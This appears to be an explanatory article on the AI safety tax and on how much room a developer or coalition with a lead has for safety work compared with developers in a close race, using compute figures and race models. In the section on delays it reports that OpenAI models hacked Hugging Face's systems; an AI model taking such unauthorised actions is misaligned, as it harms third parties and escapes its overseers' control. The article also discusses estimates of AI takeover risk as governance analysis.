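# Room for safety spending in AI: a coalition far ahead compared with a close race

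## Why safety can cost a developer its place

The safety tax is the speed, performance or efficiency that an AI developer gives up by building a safer system. Researchers also call it the alignment tax, where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A developer that accepts this loss may fall behind rivals that do not, and its slack is how much it can give up before one of them overtakes it. A recurring argument in AI governance is that slack depends on how the industry is organised. A large coalition with a long lead in technology or computing power could do slow and expensive safety work without being overtaken, while developers in a close race could not. If this is right, it is a reason to favour concentration in the AI industry, although concentration has dangers of its own.

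The argument concerns frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. In late 2026 the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta in the United States and Moonshot in China compete with them, and anyone can download Moonshot's models.

### Three uses for the same chips

Frontier developers buy large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI work consumes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides the uses of compute into three categories. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write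 code and do other paid work. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so giving more chip time to one leaves less for the others.

Gan's model assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 for customers and 5 for safety. Anthropic provides a real case, because it opened its accounts to investors in 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at most 27 percent of it on serving customers and an estimated 66 percent or more on training, research and internal use. The share of research that went to safety is known only from a sample. The Indian Express, in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, reports Anthropic's figures for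 one week in July, when about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. The share was 12 percent for the research that AI carried out itself. Some research advances both safety and capability, and a developer decides for itself how to classify it. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work that advanced both equally as capability work.

Anthropic has few idle chips on which to run safety research cheaply, because its customers want more compute than it can supply. In that half-year the company took in $16.29 billion, almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. The last dollar's worth of chips probably earns less than this average, but the figure gives some idea of the revenue a developer gives up when it moves chips from serving customers to safety research.

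Moving them from capability research costs time instead. In Gan's model the pace of progress at a given level of capability follows

pace ∝ (research share × total compute)^ε

where ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly research responds to compute. With ε at one half, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Gan's scenario has total compute doubling every six months and takes 18 months, at the starting split, to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. On those numbers, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent at the expense of capability research delays the finish by a little over half a month. Raising it to 30 percent, which halves the research share, delays the finish by about four months. A developer with a rival two months behind could pay the first of these bills and not the second.

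Charging customers instead does not change any capability date in the model. It works less well in practice, because revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of chips.

### What the tax consists of

Engineers and strategists measure the safety tax in different units. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to behave safely, has the engineer's version. Test the model before safety training and again afterwards, and call the scores J₀ and J₁. Then

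safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

If a model solves 80 percent of the test problems before a safety method is applied and 77 percent afterwards, it has lost three points of performance. If it still solves 80 percent or more, it has lost nothing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) fixes the safety target before measuring the loss, which is sensible because a method that does little for safety will usually do little harm to performance. The same paper allows the loss to be stated as the amount of training compute it is worth. This brings the engineer's measure close to the strategist's, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a burden of compute and time that slows development.

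Safety work can most obviously set a developer back by delaying its models. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Any release that depended on those runs had to wait. Delays reduce revenue because models age quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A model that comes out several months late may lose much of the time in which it could have earned the most.

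Extra testing takes staff time and lets outsiders see what a company would rather keep private. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic using employee interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR was assessing how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing, not whether a particular model was safe, but a safety test of that depth would make similar demands. Anthropic blacked out much of the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

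A developer can also move compute into safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. Gan cites this pledge as a forerunner of current proposals. The 20 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research compute in one week.

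Finally, the safer design may perform worse for as long as it is in use. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car with a limit on its speed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the closest equivalent in language models. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model further on two sets of safety examples, and the better the model did on safety, the more general ability it lost.

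The survey then defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which is too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several lines of evidence, finds that they measure different aspects of the trade-off, and concludes that they do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss of usefulness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data, needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capability. According to the paper, developers are likely to adopt the methods that reduce performance least and are easiest to implement. If so, the taxes observed in practice will understate the losses that solving the harder safety problems would cause.

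Some safety work pays for itself. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic is more guarded in its prospectus. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the company's belief that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but report that it calls the returns on its safety investment unclear. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

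A developer in any kind of race will pay for the safety that its customers can see and value. Spending more than that can make it fall behind, even if the extra safety work has some commercial value. Askell and colleagues assume only that another dollar spent on safety speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere. They also doubt that customers can push safety spending much higher, since buyers can't inspect a complex model for rare failures, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software.

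### The collective action problem

A developer that cuts back on safety keeps whatever speed it gains, while the added danger is spread over its rivals, their customers and people who have never used an AI model. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and companies generally spend too little to prevent it. Liability law partly corrects this, but a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so a very large catastrophe would cost it no more than bankruptcy.

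Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early and careful account of what happens when companies in this position race. One company cuts its safety work to move faster. The others fall in the ranking, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. The ranking ends up much as it began, but everyone's systems are more dangerous. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting.

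In a made-up example, two developers are level in a race for a prize worth 100. A careful winner has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless winner has a 20 percent chance. If a catastrophe happens, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 50. Each developer wins half the time if both are careful or both are careless, but if only one is careless, that one wins.

| Conduct | Expected result for A | Expected result for B | Chance of catastrophe |
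|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45 | 45 | 5% |
| A cuts corners, B is careful | 70 | −10 | 20% |
| Both cut corners | 30 | 30 | 20% |

A and B each do better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. So both cut corners and end up with 30 each instead of the 45 they would get if both were careful, and the risk of catastrophe is four times as high. The table leaves out everyone else's losses. Making the developers bear more of the harm helps, but only partly. If each of them lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, A would be careful as long as it expected B to be careful (−2.5 for being careful, −120 for cutting corners). If it expected B to cut corners, A would still do the same (−160 for cutting corners, −200 for being careful), because B's carelessness would endanger both and A might as well compete for the prize.

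All this assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better. They also argue that drug companies, which have every reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them pay for most of the harm a bad drug does. AI in 2019 had few such rules. Collective action problems among companies are also not always bad for the public. Customers gain from a price war, for example, which is why competition law forbids companies from agreeing to end one.

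Developers describe their own position in these terms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, including Anthropic, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the industry does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures, including how it divides its compute, to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own speed, so these remarks are weak evidence of what it would do with more room for safety spending.

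### Few developers, a large lead, a coalition

Suppose that A is so far ahead that it will win whether or not it takes care. Using the table's numbers, it gets 92.5 by taking care and 70 by cutting corners, because the extra risk no longer gains it anything. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that the wider the gap between the first company and the second, the less reason the first has to trade safety for speed. They also caution that a company that could keep future competitors out of its market would feel less pressure from customers to make its product safe, though still some.

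The comparison is between a close race, in which a small delay can change who is first, and a coalition far ahead of everyone outside it. People who discuss such a coalition often treat three separate conditions as one.

The number of developers is one of them. An industry with only two companies is highly concentrated, and if the two are level, as in the table, it is also a close race.

A company two years ahead of thirty others would have slack even though the industry is crowded. Its lead can be measured in months, as the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, or as a ratio of compute. A developer can be ahead on one measure and level on the other.

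A coalition is a group of firms or states that act together on AI development through a merger, a joint project or rules that bind them all. Two developers that are behind can merge and form a coalition with no lead. If all the leading developers accept a binding limit, their room for safety spending depends on how far ahead they are of developers that stayed out, so none of them needs to have been ahead of the others.

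Business ties do not amount to a coalition in this sense. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* sets out. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The companies depend heavily on one another, but none of these contracts gives anyone the authority to slow them all down at once.

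## How a lead creates room for safety spending

The argument that a coalition far ahead can afford safety work that developers in a close race cannot depends on five claims:

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. A developer that is ahead can lose some speed and stay ahead.
3. It will use this slack for safety.
4. The extra safety work will lower the risk of catastrophe.
5. The lead will last while the developer is using it up.

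All five have to be true. For example, if safety work didn't slow development, developers in a close race could do as much of it as anyone else. And if a leader used its slack only to increase its profits, its lead would not make anyone safer.

### Testing the five claims

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts without qualification that a developer can build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, faster and more easily by ignoring safety. Measurements of the safety tax, which test this claim, have produced mixed results, but the argument only requires that safety work slow development when it goes beyond what customers will pay for.

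Once the lead has been measured, working out whether a leader can slow down and stay ahead is mostly arithmetic. Most measurements compare released models, although a developer may be using a better one internally. This matters because, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond, which makes it harder for either side to trust the other to go slowly.

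To find out whether a leader will use its slack for safety, researchers have to look at behaviour, either in experiments where people race each other or in what companies did when they had room to be careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that falling behind makes people less careful, but it doesn't show that a company with a secure lead would use it for safety. It might prefer to serve more customers or get even further ahead.

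The claim that safety work lowers the risk is the hardest to test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The answer matters a lot in Gan's scenario, where the most capable AI would, without any protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit on monthly risk allows. Getting below the limit would require halving the danger almost six times. If all of the developer's compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

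Developing this AI takes 18 months at full speed, so a developer that can delay by a year has 30 months. That looks like enough time for the safety research, although the developer also needs some of its compute to build the AI. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and a year's delay would be too short. Gan assumed the productivity figure based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI.

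Finally, while a leader slows down, its rivals may buy more chips, copy its results or cut their own safety work. How much of the lead remains also depends on whether the leader is ahead in time or in compute. The calculations that follow are illustrations, not estimates of any real developer's position.

### Slack from a time lead

Suppose a follower would need L months to reach the leader's present capability. If safety work slows the leader by a fraction t relative to the follower, the lead shrinks by t months every month. It therefore lasts

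L / t months

At a 25 percent slowdown, a lead of 12 months lasts 48 months and a lead of one month lasts four.

| Slowdown relative to the follower | Lead of 1 month lasts | Lead of 6 months lasts | Lead of 12 months lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100% (a complete pause) | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |

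In every case the leader gives up L months of progress in total. A gentle slowdown spreads this loss over a longer period, but once the lead is gone the leader is in a close race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead" in an essay on how developers might restrain themselves. He sees it as an advantage that one cautious developer can do this without anyone else's agreement. But he adds that the leader has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone is racing, even if some are racing to get a lead they can burn.

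If progress depends on the square root of research compute, as Gan's earlier work assumes, the formula implies that a leader with no more compute than its rival could move 44 percent of its research compute to safety and slow down by 25 percent. Even in a close race, a leader could still make much smaller changes. Doubling its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute, by cutting research from 50 to 45 percent, would slow it down by about 5 percent, so a one-month lead would last more than a year and a half. If it halved its research compute instead, the same lead would be gone in less than three and a half months.

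These figures somewhat overstate the delay when compute is growing fast. A steady slowdown of this last size would delay the end of an 18-month project by more than seven months, but the delay is only about four months in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

A lead in months can also mean either how long ago the leader was where its rival is now, or how long the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up. Both can be true if the rival is slower, since it may need 12 months to cover the ground that the leader covered in six. The formula should use the 12 months, because that is how long the leader can wait.

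### Slack from a compute ratio

A leader with more compute than its rivals can afford safety work without using up its time lead. Suppose it has R times its strongest rival's compute, devotes the same share of it to research and makes equally good use of each chip. If it moves a fraction d of its research compute to safety, it still has R(1 − d) times as much research compute as the rival. It can keep up with the rival as long as this is at least 1, so the most it can divert is

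d = 1 − 1/R

This is 90 percent if R is 10 and about 9 percent if R is 1.1. The result does not depend on how strongly research responds to compute, because at the limit both developers have the same amount of compute.

If research takes half of the leader's compute, 90 percent of research compute is 45 percent of the leader's total. Even with R at 1.1, the leader could move about 4.5 percent of its total compute to safety, nearly doubling a safety share of 5 percent.

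The leader regains this kind of slack every month because its chips keep providing computing time. It can divert the same share indefinitely if R stays the same, but R may fall. Suppose the leader's compute doubles every year while the rival's doubles every six months. A ratio of 10 falls to 5 after one year, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three, and the share the leader can divert falls from 90 percent to 80, 60 and 20. A rival could also move chips from serving customers to research. If it raised its research share from 50 to 95 percent, a leader with ten times the rival's compute could still divert 81 percent, but one with 1.1 times the rival's compute would fall behind even if it diverted nothing.

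Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The United States could therefore adopt far more safety measures than anyone is asking for and still lead. The estimate leaves out a long pause, which most supporters of a pause want only if China pauses too. It also treats the United States as a single actor, but an American company deciding how much to spend on safety has to consider its American competitors, over which its lead is much smaller.

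### When rivals can copy

A follower can copy some of the leader's work. It can read published research, hire people who know how the leader's systems work, or steal the models. It can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose copying makes the follower's compute worth three times as much. If the leader has 10 times the follower's research compute, the effective ratio falls to 3.3, and the leader can divert 70 percent of its research compute to safety instead of 90. If the leader has only 1.1 times as much, the ratio falls to 0.37, and the follower gains on the leader even if the leader diverts nothing.

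Copying works less well as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. It can therefore shrink a lead quickly without being enough to put the follower in front. Copying also means that the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A follower that only copied would slow down as much as the leader, so t would be zero in the formula for a time lead.

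Better security reduces copying, so it can increase a leader's slack without more chips. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers follow closely. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against both. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit from such measures, so its estimate is not disinterested. Better security also has a drawback for the argument, because the leader's slowdown no longer slows a follower that can't copy it.

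### Five members and one outsider

If five developers have 2 units of compute each and an outsider has 1, the five together have ten times the outsider's compute, but none has a lead over the other four. A member that diverts research compute to safety on its own will fall behind the others, so its advantage over the outsider doesn't give it room to do so.

| Arrangement | Strongest rival | R | Research compute it can divert |
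|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five acts alone | Another member, with 2 units | 1 | 0% |
| All five obey a common rule but do research separately | The outsider, with 1 unit | 2 | 50% |
| All five pool their research | The outsider, with 1 unit | 10 | 90% |
| Four pool their research and the fifth stays out | The fifth developer, with 2 units | 4 | 75% |

The coalition's five members get this room for safety spending only if they act together. A common rule removes the pressure to keep up with one another, but five separate research programmes, each with only twice the outsider's compute, will repeat much of the same work. To use their full ten-to-one advantage in compute, the members have to share their results or do the research together.

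Pooling also protects a coalition if a member leaves. If one of five developers leaves, the other four still have four times its compute if they pool their research. If the four follow a rule but work separately, each is only level with the fifth, and none can divert anything to safety without falling behind. These figures assume that a joint programme gets as much out of each chip as a single company does. A coalition that is slow to make decisions or cannot move staff between members would have less slack than the table shows.

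### Plans for leads of different lengths

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorts strategies by how much time and political support is available for each in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Redwood works on keeping AI systems under control.

| Plan | What provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
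| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |

In Plan D the company as a whole does little, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E there is almost no dedicated safety effort, and the priority is to increase political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are his judgments, and the plans differ in much more than time, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of a longer lead. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

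The ten years in Plan A come from an agreement under which the main competitors all slow down, not from a ten-year lead. Plan B depends on a real lead over other countries, and Plan C on a real lead over other companies. A company with Plan C's lead of two to nine months could pause for only that long, or it could slow down by 25 percent and spread the time over eight to 36 months.

The AI Futures Project published a later version of these plans in 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes a world that follows Plan A and delays superintelligence until 2040, which it recommends rather than predicts. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow down and check that the other is doing so, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan B would gain time by sabotaging other countries' AI projects, so the leader would create its lead by force. Plan C is called "Burn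 the Lead".

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough working notes on how a company should carry out Plan C. The notes assume a lead of one to 12 months, a slightly wider range than Greenblatt gave in 2025. They also assume that the company's leaders take the danger seriously and would accept a delay of several months, although they would still be inclined to press ahead. The notes therefore take for granted that the leading company will use its spare time for safety work. Their authors expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows the plan, because a lead of this length does not leave enough time for safety work.

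### When to spend the lead

A time lead allows a limited amount of delay, so the leader has to choose when to use it. Its ultimate lead, the one it will have when it is ready to build systems that could cause a catastrophe, is the one that matters, and its current lead may not predict this well.

A three-month lead can represent a much larger gap in capability later in AI development than it does early on. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The first three months cover about 4 percent of the distance from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and the last three months cover about half. A follower three months behind would be almost level with the leader at the start but only about halfway there when the leader finished.

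A lead is also more useful for safety if it comes from the other developer slowing down than from the leader speeding up. Suppose two developers are both 24 months away from building a dangerous system. If one speeds up and gets there in 12 months, it has a 12-month lead, but the other still arrives in 24. If the other instead slows down and needs 36 months, the lead is still 12 months, but there are 36 months for safety work before both can build the system.

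Gan works out what a pause is worth at different times, treating the rival as a fixed deadline. For a short pause, the reduction in total danger per month is

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the present model in use during the pause. A is large and w is small at the start, but A falls and w rises over time. After about month 16 of an 18-month period, a pause that leaves safety research at its usual level makes a catastrophe more likely. A 12-month pause at the start, with capability research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent.

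An early pause also frees compute later if the developer keeps adding chips. In Gan's scenario, the developer's compute quadruples in a year. After pausing for that year, the developer can follow its original development plan with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the difference for safety research or customers and still finish only a year late.

There are also reasons to wait, since stronger AI may make safety research more productive and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the 12-month pause is just after month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. This difference is small, since either pause lowers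 the risk by about 45 percentage points. If only one of the two changes occurs, waiting gains almost nothing.

The notes on Plan C put more weight on waiting. They recommend that a company with a short lead keep going until its AI systems can take over AI research and safety research. It should then pause and work on making the systems trustworthy before handing the research over to them. By that time AI can do much of the safety work, and researchers can study systems close to the ones they are worried about. The company accepts some risk of losing control of its systems on the way. It should also save part of its lead, because the AI systems that take over will need time to make their successors safe.

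A company with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time for a second pause later. According to the notes, a company could also slow down early if its security is so poor that its foreign rivals advance mostly by stealing from it. It would lose almost none of its lead, since its rivals would slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe a pacing strategy, in which the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, the leader has used up its whole lead and the system may still be unsafe. Safety research advances at a fixed speed in this model, so a leader can give it more time but cannot speed it up by spending more.

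Gan and the notes on Plan C differ less than they seem to on when to pause. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already automate coding, and his calculations do not cover earlier pauses. In the notes, the pause would come somewhat later, when AI can take over research as a whole. On either view, a company with a lead of only a few months has little reason to use it up while its AI is still far from both points.

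A leader whose slack comes from having more compute than its rival has less need to save that slack. If it diverts 90 percent of its research compute to safety this year, it can do the same next year, provided the compute ratio holds. It cannot save undiverted compute for later, but it can use that compute to extend its time lead. If it has ten times its rival's compute and progress depends on the square root of research compute, it would gain about two months of lead for every month of research at full speed. It would also reach the dangerous stage sooner, having done less safety work.

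## How leaders and followers behave in models and experiments

Calculating a leader's slack shows the most it could spend on safety before a rival overtakes it, but not how much it would choose to spend or how the follower would respond. Game theorists study these choices by specifying what each side wants and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. Experimenters pay people to play a simplified race, or have language models play it.

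### A race with a single decision

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early formal account of how competition affects safety in AI development. Each team in their model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability s the AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

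Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, since a disaster would destroy its own prize. But the more precautions it takes, the easier it becomes for the follower to overtake it by taking fewer. To draw level with a leader at safety s, the follower has to go down to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

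(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

| Gap between first and second | Winner's safety at enmity 1 | Winner's safety at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% |

At enmity 1, a leader with a gap of 0.1 wins and then causes a disaster nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for a leader with a gap of 0.9. In both cases the leader uses its entire lead for safety, so a larger lead leaves more room for it. With more than two teams, the gap between the first and the second still determines how safe the winner is.

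At enmity 0.5, the leader can spend twice its lead on safety. A follower that took no precautions could then overtake it, but would rather see the leader succeed than win by taking that risk. The leader's room for safety therefore depends on both the size of its lead and how badly its rival wants to avoid losing, and halving the enmity increases that room as much as doubling the lead.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The pledge makes losing less bad relative to winning, so it works like lower enmity. Suppose the firms start at enmity 1, pledge half of the prize, and value the donated half at 60 percent of what it would be worth to them as profit. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.5 raises its safety from 50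 to 80 percent.

The model supports the claim that a lead makes room for safety, but it assumes that the leader will use that room. A team gets the same prize whether it wins narrowly or easily, so it gains nothing by keeping its lead, and it can't use the lead to earn money or shut out competitors. Its only use for the lead is to work on safety, which it has reason to do because a disaster would leave it with nothing.

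### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know both capabilities with teams that know only their own and teams that know neither. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in ability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

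| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.25, μ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 19% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's thinks the gap is probably large in one direction or the other. A small cut in safety would rarely change who wins, so it isn't worth the risk. But a team that knows its rival is just behind can see that a small cut will decide the race.

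Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. A disaster can then happen only if the winner is weak, which means every team in the race was weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams can end up in a dangerous race if their capabilities are close.

At low enmity, the last two rows switch places. A leader then needs a gap of only 0.25 to be completely safe, and teams that can see each other's capabilities will often find a gap that large. A weak team that can see only its own capability will cut its precautions even if its rival is far behind.

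The result applies to teams that decide once. No team can respond after seeing a rival cut its precautions, so teams can use information only to judge how much they would gain by cutting their own.

### A race in which the firms can respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, choosing any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it continues even if the leader pauses, until the threshold catches up.

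Before a disaster, each firm's profit at any moment is

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

with α larger than β. A firm therefore earns more when it improves and less when its rival does, and both earn more if they improve together. They care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

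In this model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until the follower catches up, but the follower can't reduce it by slowing down. So in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader waits at a chosen distance above the threshold, possibly zero. Once the follower catches up, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them, then advance together at the threshold's speed.

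The leader doesn't always wait for safety research to catch up. If that research is very far behind, waiting would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to danger for too long, so the leader races on even under the pacing strategy. A lead therefore results in a pause only if safety research is close enough to catch up.

Whether pacing is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen above the threshold. The limits are simplest if this rate is constant. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

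| Hazard | Which strategies are in equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the growth in profit that each firm gives up if both pace instead of racing. When the hazard is below this limit, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and neither will keep a promise to slow down. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down on its own. When the hazard is above this limit, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because firms gain less by running ahead of the research. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits in the example would be 0.2 and 0.4.

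Between the limits, the leader's choice depends on how it expects its rival to behave. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing is worth as much as it would be at a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader expects the follower to race forever, racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396, so it does better by racing. If it expects the follower to pace once they are level, slowing down is worth about 0.370 and becomes the better choice.

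A longer lead can make this leader less careful. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the model's formulas imply that the leader does better to slow down only if its lead is shorter than about 0.29. A leader further ahead would have to wait longer for the follower to draw level, losing its extra profit in the meantime, so it would rather keep the lead and accept the danger.

This conflicts with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger gap always allows more safety and the leader always takes it. The results differ because a lead in their single-decision race is useful only for safety, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it earns money for as long as it lasts, which is closer to the position of a company that sells access to its models. When the hazard is above the upper limit, the conflict disappears, and a leader at the threshold slows down however far ahead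 it is. A coalition with a long lead and a strong interest in profit would therefore have to believe that the danger is large before it gave up any of its lead for safety.

### Hidden progress

In a second version of the model, each firm releases what it has built after a fixed delay, and its rival can't see it until then. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival for each unit of time the switch stays secret.

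If the hazard is between the two limits, pacing is then stable only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09 of that time, so firms that see only a moderate danger would have to watch each other almost continuously. If the hazard is above the upper limit, firms can pace however long the delay is, although racing also remains an equilibrium when there is a delay.

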